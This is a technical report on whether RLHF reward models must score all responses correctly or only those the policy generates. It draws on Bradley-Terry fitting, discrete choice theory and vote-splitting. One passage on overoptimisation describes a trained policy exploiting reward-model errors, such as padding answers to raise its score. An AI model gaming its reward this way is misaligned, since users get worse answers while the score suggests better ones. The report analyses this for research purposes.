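# Must a reward model be consistent over all responses, or only over those the policy generates?

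## How preference reward models work and what "consistent" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) recounts how work on RLHF began with control tasks and moved through text summarisation to general chat models.

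Developers rely on comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as the core intuition behind the method. However, the scores learned from comparisons are only estimates. Reinforcement learning theory developed around rewards that the problem itself fixes, such as a win under the rules of a game. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the same subject, points out that a learned reward model is only a noisy stand-in. It therefore matters whether the scores must be right for every text a language model could write, only for the texts the policy does write, or for some range in between. This is hard to settle partly because researchers often use "consistent" to mean "right" here, and the word has at least four meanings.

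### From sampled responses to a trained policy

Training usually starts from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. This model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard set-up. Developers draw a prompt $x$, sample two responses from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and ask an annotator to pick the better one. The comparison distribution, meaning the distribution of the responses that annotators compare, is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

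Practice is looser than this. Lambert reports that developers want comparisons of outputs from the current family of models and call such data "on-policy", although the term strictly means responses from the policy at that moment of training. This report uses the strict sense from here on. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists other possible sources for the rejected response: an earlier checkpoint, a generator meant to produce bad answers, or a human writer. The choice of source limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the labels provide a good deal of information about format and refusals but very little about subtle falsehoods. The chosen response is also only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

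The reward model turns these choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred with probability one half. A response whose reward is one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher about 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which the formula holds exactly: each response has a fixed true reward, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic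 distribution.

Fitting the reward model $r_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, means choosing the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning response, $y_l$ for the losing one, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled comparisons, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

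The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it, and the raw score of a single response has no meaning by itself. The loss is averaged over the comparison distribution, so a response that annotators never see has no direct effect on the parameters.

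A response in an RLHF dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer the score of a new response from its resemblance to others. How far such inferences hold is an empirical question. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models. The 130 models there took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each.

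The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is a penalty for straying from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

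$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that were rare under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Both averages now run over responses from the policy being trained. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes the usual procedure: for each prompt, the trainer samples a response from the latest policy instead of using a pre-existing one.

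The comparison distribution thus stays where it was while the policy moves, and the objective itself explains why. For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises $J$ has an exact form, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that one in a thousand answers from the reference policy has an unusual style, and that the reward model scores that style two points above everything else. The best policy then uses the style about 5% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 75% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. Yet annotators would have seen the style only about twenty times among the 20,000 responses in a set of 10,000 comparisons. These percentages are the same whether the two-point lead reflects real quality or a mistake in the fit.

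Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed dataset, from online RLHF. Each round of online RLHF samples new responses from the current policy, collects preferences on them, and updates both the reward model and the policy.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

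In one sense of the word, annotators' choices are consistent if a single scale of rewards could have produced them. An annotator who prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A fails this test, because no three rewards could satisfy all three preferences. The Bradley-Terry model also constrains the odds. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. People who choose A over C only four times in five violate the model, even though their choices still rank the three responses in a clear order. A related requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two options stay the same when others are added or removed. Better training of the reward model cannot make inconsistent choices consistent, and Lambert doubts that human preferences meet such conditions, since they shift during labelling, depend on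 framing, and combine helpfulness, tone, length and much else into one number.

In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it converges to its target as the data grow without limit. With a consistent method, a reward model that misjudges the gap between two responses by a full point after a thousand comparisons should have an error close to zero given enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that neural-network reward models converge to the true reward, up to an additive constant, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the numerical features the model receives. Ackermann and colleagues instead assume misspecification, meaning that no setting of the parameters reproduces the true preferences. The fit then still converges, but to the best approximation on the comparison distribution. A different distribution generally has a different best approximation, so the same procedure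 can be consistent for one target but not for another.

Order consistency asks for less than correct rewards. Sun and colleagues require only that the learned reward $\hat r$ put any two responses in the same order as the true reward $r$:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

No real reward model orders every pair correctly, so researchers measure the share of pairs that it does. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used this measure and called it accuracy. Lambert and Calandra report that, in the work they reviewed, accuracy on held-out human comparisons usually peaked at 60 to 75%. Accuracy depends on which pairs are counted, so Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it relative to a stated distribution over pairs in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. For example, a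 reward model might order 90% of pairs from the reference policy correctly and 60% of pairs from the trained policy, and both figures would be correct.

A developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the reward model to put them in the correct order. Correct order is not quite enough for the objective $J$, because doubling every reward keeps the order the same but changes the best policy just as halving $\beta$ would. In the example above, halving $\beta$ raised the share of answers in the unusual style from 5% to 75%.

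In the remaining sense, a reward model is consistent if it gives the same score to texts with the same content. For example, it would score "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" equally as answers to the same question. Lambert and Calandra describe this as invariance to changes that maintain meaning, and they list the lack of it among the known problems of reward models. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because two sampled responses are seldom paraphrases of each other. Consistency of this kind is little evidence on its own that a reward model is good, since a model that scored every text zero would also have it.

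### Two views of where the scores must be right

On one view, which may be called the on-policy view, only the policy's own responses matter. Razin and colleagues state that during RLHF the reward model scores only on-policy responses to the training prompts. Each update samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above expectation, so the score a response would have received has no effect if the response is never sampled. Razin and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy on benchmarks of other models' responses may mislead when those responses differ substantially from the policy's.

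There is also a practical argument against requiring consistency over all responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model uses to build text), there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Almost all are gibberish that no policy will ever emit. Requiring correct scores for them would waste annotators' time and the reward model's capacity.

The moving-policy view accepts the premise but denies that it narrows the task much, because the reward model helps to determine the policy's responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) warns that reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly as the policy changes, and that the policy then exploits the gap between the learned and the true reward. Optimisation raises the probability of whatever scores highly, including responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Zhao gives the example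 of annotators who favour detailed answers because the short ones left out important qualifications. Length then predicts preference in the data, and a policy trained on the resulting scores can end up padding its answers. If it does, the reward model's error on long-winded answers, which hardly mattered at the start, affects typical output. Researchers call the general pattern overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher score still indicates a better response.

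Mistakes are harder to notice when the reward model scores responses too low than when it scores them too high. If it scores an excellent kind of response too low, training makes that kind rarer. A check on the policy's own responses then looks better and better, even though the policy still rarely produces those excellent responses. This is awkward for the on-policy view, because the responses it leaves out include some that are absent only because the reward model was wrong about them.

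Still, "errors anywhere" is too strong if taken literally. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that, when rewards span $R$ points, no response can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference policy. With a range of two points and $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is about 3,000, so a response that began with a probability of one in a billion stays below one in 300,000. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor exceeds $10^{17}$, and the bound is too loose to offer much protection.

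The two views differ on whether the reward model must be consistent for the current policy, the final one, or every policy that training might reach. Someone who holds the on-policy view can address drift by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, but this is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Ackermann and colleagues judge it computationally infeasible to retrain the reward model after every policy update, even without new labels. Between updates to the reward model, the policy trains on scores from a model fitted to earlier policies.

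A reward model that was right everywhere would remove the need to choose between the views. But *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on the distribution of the responses. The scores that fit best on the reference policy's responses can then differ from those that fit best on a later policy's, so a developer with one reward model has to decide whose responses it should fit.

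## Choice theory: when one reward scale can represent people's choices

A developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to any set of comparisons, even if no single reward scale underlies them. Discrete-choice theory, which psychologists and economists developed to explain how people pick one option from several, gives the exact conditions under which such a scale exists. One of those conditions also determines whether a developer can safely ignore the responses that annotators never see. The theory applies to language models with almost no change. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides, Koyejo equates the "utility" of choice models with the "reward" of reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) treat the prompt as the context of a choice, each response as an item, and the responses on the annotator's screen as the menu.

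### Luce's axiom and the logit model

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Let $P(x\mid S)$ be the probability that a person picks option $x$ from the menu $S$. For any smaller menu $T$ inside $S$ that contains $x$, the axiom requires

$$P(x\mid S) = P(x\mid T)\sum_{y\in T}P(y\mid S)$$

Picking $x$ from ten options is then like settling on a shortlist and choosing from the shortlist as if the rest did not exist. Dividing this equation by the same equation for another option $y$ in $T$ gives

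$$\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(y\mid S)} = \frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(y\mid T)}$$

This equation is the exact form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If every probability is positive, each option has a weight $v(x)$, and its probability of being chosen from any menu that includes it is its weight divided by the total weight on that menu. The probability of choosing $x$ from the full menu can serve as $v(x)$. Writing the weight as $e^{r(x)}$ gives the multinomial logit model, which on a menu of two is the Bradley-Terry model.

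Random utility models reach the same formula from another direction. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), supposes that a person choosing a home gives option $i$ the utility $r_i + \varepsilon_i$ and takes the option with the highest total. The term $r_i$ depends on attributes that the researcher observes, and $\varepsilon_i$ collects everything else. Suppose that the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and that each follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If $\varepsilon_i = t$, option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+r_i-r_j)})$. Independence allows these probabilities to be multiplied over all rivals. Averaging the product over the possible values of $t$ gives

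$$P(i) = \int e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_j e^{r_j-r_i}\Big)dt = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{r_j-r_i}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Substituting $s=e^{-t}$ solves the integral in one step. With two options, only the difference between the noise terms matters. If the terms are independent Gumbel variables, this difference follows the logistic distribution, as Sun and colleagues assume for annotators' biases.

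### Buses, symphonies and paraphrases

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails when options resemble each other. In his example, a listener chooses among a record of a Debussy quartet and two records of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose the listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven record three times in five and has no preference between the two Beethovens. Luce's weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so the axiom implies that the listener picks the Debussy from all three with probability 3/7. The listener would therefore choose a Beethoven record more often than not, despite preferring the Debussy to either one.

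Later writers moved the example to transport. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe two buses of different colours and a train, with each option chosen half the time from every pair. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, works through a version with a car. If the car and a bus are equally attractive, half of travellers drive. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, the logit model predicts that only a third of travellers drive, although the new bus gives drivers no reason to switch. If half still drive and the buses split the rest, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. The derivation of the logit model assumes independent noise, but that assumption fails here because someone who dislikes buses for an unobserved reason dislikes both of them.

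Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) apply the objection to text in *RLHF and IIA*. Their example has three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If all three have equal rewards, a logit model gives "dog" a probability of one half when "cat" is the only alternative, but one third when "feline" is added, even though "feline" means the same as "cat". Nearly every message has close equivalents, so Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences over text do not satisfy IIA.

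This paradox appears only when people choose among three options at once. In the bus example, choices split evenly within every pair, so giving all three options equal rewards reproduces the pairwise choices exactly. For this reason, Xu and colleagues consider the flaw less pronounced in the usual RLHF method, which fits rewards to pairs, than in variants that use longer menus or other training objectives.

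Similarity between options can still affect pairwise choices. McFadden generalises the logit model with a parameter $s$, between 0 and 1, for how much unobserved noise two similar options share. When a person compares one of these options with an outside option, the log-odds are the difference in reward, as usual. When they compare the two similar options, the log-odds are the difference in reward divided by $1-s$, because the shared noise cancels and a small difference has more effect. Suppose one of two near-identical drafts is half a point better than the other, and an unrelated answer has the same reward as the worse draft. People would choose the better draft over the unrelated answer 62% of the time. They would choose it over the worse draft 73% of the time with $s=0.5$ and more than 99% with $s=0.9$, while a Bradley-Terry model would predict 62% in both cases. Two samples from one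 policy often resemble each other, so comparisons between them may suggest larger gaps in reward than comparisons with responses from elsewhere.

### Testing pairs for a common scale

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to another equals the difference in their rewards. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 2/3 (odds of 2 to 1) and B to C with probability 3/4 (3 to 1). The reward differences add, so the odds multiply, and the model requires annotators to prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. If they choose A over C only 80% of the time, no three rewards can reproduce their choices, because the first two pairs imply that A's reward is 1.79 points higher than C's, while the third implies a difference of 1.39.

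If nobody compares A with C, rewards of $\log 6$ for A, $\log 3$ for B and 0 for C fit the remaining data exactly. They would fit just as well even if annotators would have preferred C to A. A perfect fit to these comparisons is no evidence that a common scale exists, because no result on the two observed pairs could have ruled one out.

The same reasoning gives a general count. Let annotators compare $E$ different pairs among $n$ responses, and let the pairs connect the responses, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other. It takes $n-1$ pairs to connect $n$ responses, and these pairs fix all the differences in reward. Every further pair closes a loop, and around a loop the log-odds must sum to zero. The Bradley-Terry model therefore faces

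$$E-(n-1)$$

independent constraints. Comparing all pairs of four responses gives three constraints, and comparing all pairs of nine gives 28. Tang and Feng recall that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, had annotators rank several responses to each prompt and then converted each ranking into all the pairs it implied. Loops of this kind are a weaker test than the count suggests. One annotator's ranking can't contain a cycle, so only the odds across many annotators who rank the same responses can reveal a conflict.

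Most preference datasets contain no loops. If each response appears in only one comparison, $N$ comparisons involve $2N$ responses in $N$ separate pairs. There are then no constraints, so any labels would be consistent with a single reward scale.

Estimating a choice probability also takes many labels. In the example above, a researcher would need roughly 400 judgements on each of the three pairs for the difference between odds of 4 to 1 and the required 6 to 1 to reach twice its standard error. Luce concluded that a reliable test of his axiom would take very large samples.

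### Which rewards the comparisons determine

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, and Xu and colleagues note that in the logit model no other change to the rewards preserves them. In other random utility models the unit of reward is also arbitrary, as Koyejo points out, but the logit model fixes it through the spread of its noise. The constant does no harm in RLHF, and may even differ from prompt to prompt, because the factor $Z(x)$ in the formula for the best policy cancels it.

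This freedom matters more when the comparisons for one prompt fall into disconnected groups. Suppose that annotators compare A only with B, both plain prose, and C only with D, both bulleted lists. Adding two points to the rewards of C and D leaves every observed probability unchanged, but with $\beta=0.5$ it multiplies the lists' probability relative to the prose answers by about 55 under the best policy. The data give no basis for choosing between the policies with and without this shift. Comparing B with C would connect the groups and determine the offset between them. But the comparisons would still form no loop, so an error in that one pair would shift both lists relative to both prose answers without producing any contradiction.

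However, a reward model applies what it learns from some responses to others through the features they share, as McFadden's model does by writing utility as a weighted sum of observed attributes. Shared features can place groups of responses on one scale even when no comparison links the groups, but only by assumption, and only where the compared responses differ in those features. If reward depends on accuracy and length, and the two responses in every pair have the same length, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on length. If the policy later begins to write longer answers, their scores will depend on the reward model's initial settings and how it generalises.

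Knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another narrows the gap somewhat. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that if people prefer A strongly to C but only weakly to B, then B should beat C, even if nobody has compared them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences of 95% and 60% imply that B beats C about 93% of the time. An ordinary label records only which response won. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore say that standard RLHF must learn strength entirely from how the model generalises between comparisons. If each score could be set separately, training on a pair with one label would push the winner's lead towards infinity, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

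### Many rankings instead of one scale

A population's choices can fail the chain test even if each person's preferences are consistent. A broader theory gives each person a ranking of the options and treats the population as a probability distribution over rankings. Choice probabilities have a random-utility representation if some such distribution produces them. The logit model is a special case.

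How to test for such a representation depends on which menus the researcher observes. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, considered the case in which all menus are observable. Their condition uses an alternating sum over every menu $E$ that contains a given menu $D$:

$$K(D,x)=\sum_{E\supseteq D}(-1)^{|E\setminus D|}\,P(x\mid E)\;\ge\;0$$

Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, explains why the sum cannot be negative. If a distribution over rankings produces the choices, the sum $K(D,x)$ is the probability that a person ranks $x$ above everything else in $D$ but below everything outside it. In the bus example, with $D$ containing the car and the red bus, the sum for the red bus is $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$, the share of people who rank the blue bus first, the red bus second and the car last. The other sums are also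 non-negative, so the travellers' choices have a random-utility representation even though they violate IIA. The condition would fail if adding a third option raised an existing option's share from 50% to 60%. Block and Marschak showed that the condition is necessary, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that it is also sufficient.

Preference data cannot supply what this test needs. Ten responses form 1,023 possible menus, and annotators who compare pairs see at most 45 of them. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the condition for the case in which a researcher observes only some menus. Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, states it as follows. Take any finite list of choices $x_j$ from observed menus $B_j$, with repeats allowed. The sum of their probabilities must not exceed the largest number of those choices that any one ranking would make:

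$$\sum_j P(x_j\mid B_j)\;\le\;\max_{\succ}\,\#\{j: x_j \text{ is the best option in } B_j \text{ under} \succ\}$$

Border applies this to three options, where people choose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each with probability $\alpha$. No ranking agrees with all three choices, and some agree with two, so $3\alpha$ can be at most 2. Applying the same argument to the reversed choices gives the lower limit. A random-utility representation exists exactly when $1/3 \le \alpha \le 2/3$, while the Bradley-Terry model allows only $\alpha=1/2$. At $\alpha=2/3$, a third of the population ranks the options $x,y,z$, a third $y,z,x$, and a third $z,x,y$. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer $x$ to $y$, two-thirds prefer $y$ to $z$, and two-thirds prefer $z$ to $x$, so no reward scale can match all three majority preferences.

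The Bradley-Terry model is also much stricter in ordinary cases than the assumption that each person ranks the responses consistently. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 3/4, a population of people with consistent rankings can prefer A to C with any probability from 5/12 to 1, while Bradley-Terry requires exactly 6/7. Evidence that each annotator has sensible preferences therefore gives little support for using a single reward.

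McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, brought the two solutions together. Border shows that linear programming can check the McFadden-Richter condition for a finite set of options, but the program has one unknown per ranking, and ten responses have more than 3.6 million rankings. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves the theorem in a single paragraph. The condition is still hard to use, though, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer complained that such axioms are hard to interpret.

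### Estimating from a sample of the alternatives

McFadden's work on housing also dealt with a problem like the one in RLHF. A city has too many dwellings for a researcher to list every one a household might have chosen. So he took the dwelling the household did choose, added a few others, and estimated the model as if the household had chosen from this small set.

Let $C$ be the full set of options and let $q(D\mid i)$ be the probability that the researcher draws the subset $D$ when the person has chosen $i$. The chance that the person chose $i$ and the researcher drew $D$ is $P(i\mid C)\,q(D\mid i)$. Under the logit model, $P(i\mid C)$ is $e^{r_i}$ divided by a sum over all of $C$. That sum is the same for every option, so it cancels when the options in $D$ are compared with each other:

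$$P(i\mid D\text{ drawn})=\frac{\exp\big(r_i+\log q(D\mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j\in D}\exp\big(r_j+\log q(D\mid j)\big)}$$

The term $\log q$ corrects for how the researcher built the subset. McFadden showed that maximising the likelihood with this correction gives statistically consistent estimates, under standard regularity conditions, if the sampling rule satisfies what he called positive conditioning. This means that if the researcher could draw $D$ after a person chose $i$, the researcher could also draw $D$ after the person chose any other option in $D$. If $D$ is equally likely to be drawn whichever of its options the person chose, which he called uniform conditioning, the corrections cancel and the researcher can use the ordinary likelihood.

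Suppose a city has 900 flats and 100 houses, all equally attractive. Nine households in ten choose a flat, only because there are more of them. A researcher pairs each chosen dwelling with a random one of the other type, so the flat is the chosen dwelling in nine pairs out of ten. Without the correction, the model would give flats a lead of 2.2 points. But a particular pair has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn if the household chose the flat, and a 1 in 900 chance if it chose the house. The logarithms of these chances also differ by 2.2, so the corrected lead is zero.

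In the standard RLHF set-up, the developer draws both responses before the annotator chooses, so the draw cannot depend on the label. Uniform conditioning therefore holds, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs no correction. It may need one if developers select pairs by their outcome. Tang and Feng report that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. If annotators instead ranked A, B and C from the chain above by picking the best, then the better of the remaining two, each time according to the logit model, they would put A first and C last 45% of the time and the reverse about 3.3% of the time. A developer who kept only the top and bottom responses would find that A beats C by 13.5 to 1. McFadden's correction would recover the true odds of 6 to 1.

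Suppose a developer labels responses by source, always marking a strong model's response as preferred and a response from a generator built to write bad answers as rejected. This procedure could never record the bad answer as the winner, so positive conditioning fails. The labels contain no information about how much people prefer one response to the other, and no correction can recover it.

Within these limits, McFadden's result supports the on-policy view. If IIA holds and some setting of the reward model's parameters gives the true rewards, the odds between two of the policy's responses don't depend on the responses it never produces. A developer can leave those out of the comparisons and still learn the correct reward differences among the rest. The comparison distribution affects how much data each difference needs, but not the value its estimate converges to. When the policy changes,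 comparisons between its new and old responses extend the same scale, and the earlier differences remain valid.

IIA makes the omission harmless because it lets the sum over the full set cancel. McFadden warned that IIA is less likely to hold for long lists of similar dwellings. Guevara and Ben-Akiva, who study transport choices, stress that his sampling result requires the true model to be logit. They add that large choice sets easily violate this requirement, since nearby homes share qualities that the researcher does not observe. A prompt has far more possible responses than any city has homes, and many of those responses are paraphrases of one another.

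## Choice theory: when the learned ranking depends on which responses were compared

By McFadden's sampling result, a developer can leave responses out of the comparisons as long as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds. When IIA fails, the choice of which responses to compare can determine which of two responses gets the higher score, even with unlimited data and no change in preferences.

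### Vote-splitting on longer menus

Xu and colleagues show the problem in a population of two groups, each of which likes a different kind of message and is indifferent between messages of that kind. Suppose 60% of people like the first kind and 40% like the second, and every annotator chooses among the same three messages, two of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits its votes between its two messages, so the three messages receive shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model reproduces these shares exactly by scoring the minority's message $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29 points, above each of the others. A policy that maximises this reward will write what the minority likes. If annotators had instead chosen between one message of each kind, the majority's message would have scored $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41 points, higher than the minority's.

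The policy's own sampling is enough to produce such menus. In the general version of the result, each menu contains $k$ messages that the reference policy generates independently, and the policy writes the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$. The reward model has one score for each kind. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the data grow and the KL penalty loses weight relative to the reward, the trained policy stops writing the majority's kind altogether if the majority's share of the population is below

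$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{k}}{1-\zeta^{k}-(1-\zeta)^{k}}$$

$F$ is the average share of the majority's messages on menus that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal scores, the logit model would predict that annotators pick the majority's kind with frequency $F$. If they pick it less often, its fitted score must be lower than the other kind's.

If the reference policy writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, $F$ is exactly 0.6 with three messages per menu, so a 60% majority only ties. With four messages, $F$ is 0.66 and the same majority loses. As menus lengthen, $F$ approaches 0.8. A policy that writes both kinds equally often causes no such reversal, since $F(1/2)=1/2$ for every menu length. With four messages per menu, the 60% majority starts to lose once the policy writes its kind more than about 68% of the time. A developer who kept collecting four-way choices from the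 current policy could therefore see the reward begin to favor the minority's kind just as training made the majority's kind common, even though every response compared was on-policy.

When $k=2$, the formula gives $F=1/2$ whatever the policy writes, so a majority can't lose in this way when annotators compare pairs.

Xu and colleagues also tried the two formats on a reward model built from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time regardless of how many answers it was shown. After 800 queries with one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the choice on about 70% of test pairs, the highest accuracy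 the simulated disagreement allows. After 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. This is expected, because 70% split three ways gives each GPT-4 answer about 23%, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the same mistake as the two-score model in the theorem. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers chose the three-to-one menus and used one prompt and simulated annotators.

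Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from longer menus into pairs, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what annotators report. If they name only their favourite, and the developer records it as beating everything else on the menu, the minority's message in the three-message example still beats each of the others by 40% to 30%. If they rank the whole menu, 60% of them place both majority messages above the minority's, and the pairs give the right order.

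Some training methods fail even when responses are compared in pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of people's preferences, uses the policy's log-probabilities as rewards. If 60% of people prefer one kind of message to another, the policy learns to make each message of the preferred kind 1.5 times as likely as each message of the other kind. With 10 possible messages of the preferred kind and 100 of the other, it writes the preferred kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer has many more equivalent phrasings than a short one.

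### Pairwise scores as average win rates

Comparing responses in pairs prevents vote-splitting, but the resulting scores still depend on which responses annotators compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which they define as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the grant.

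Their main theorem shows that a pairwise fit combines such differences by ranking responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to another. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, and a reward function that can give each response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.

In the standard RLHF set-up, pairs are not uniform, because a policy generates some responses far more often than others. The theorem has a close counterpart for this case. Let $m$ be the comparison distribution, from which the developer draws both responses independently, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a)=1/2$. The expected loss is

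$$L(r)=-\sum_{a,b}m(a)\,m(b)\,p(a,b)\,\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r_a$ is zero. Dividing that condition by $m(a)$ gives

$$\sum_b m(b)\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b m(b)\,p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the $m$-weighted Borda count, the probability that $a$ beats a random response from $m$. The left-hand side is that probability computed from the fitted scores. For fixed scores $r_b$, it is an increasing function of $r_a$, and the function is the same for every response. One response therefore scores higher than another exactly when its weighted Borda count is higher. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a result of this form for weights that the developer sets.

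If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every choice of $m$ gives the same order. Otherwise the order can change. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. These figures fail the chain test, since the first and last would require 93% to prefer A to C. The weighted Borda counts under two comparison distributions are:

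| Shares of A, B and C among compared responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.375 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.275 |

B scores highest in the first case and A in the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. B's score is 0.46 points higher than A's in the first case and 0.25 lower in the second. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and $\beta=0.25$, the best policy writes B about six times as often as A in the first case, and A almost three times as often as B in the second.

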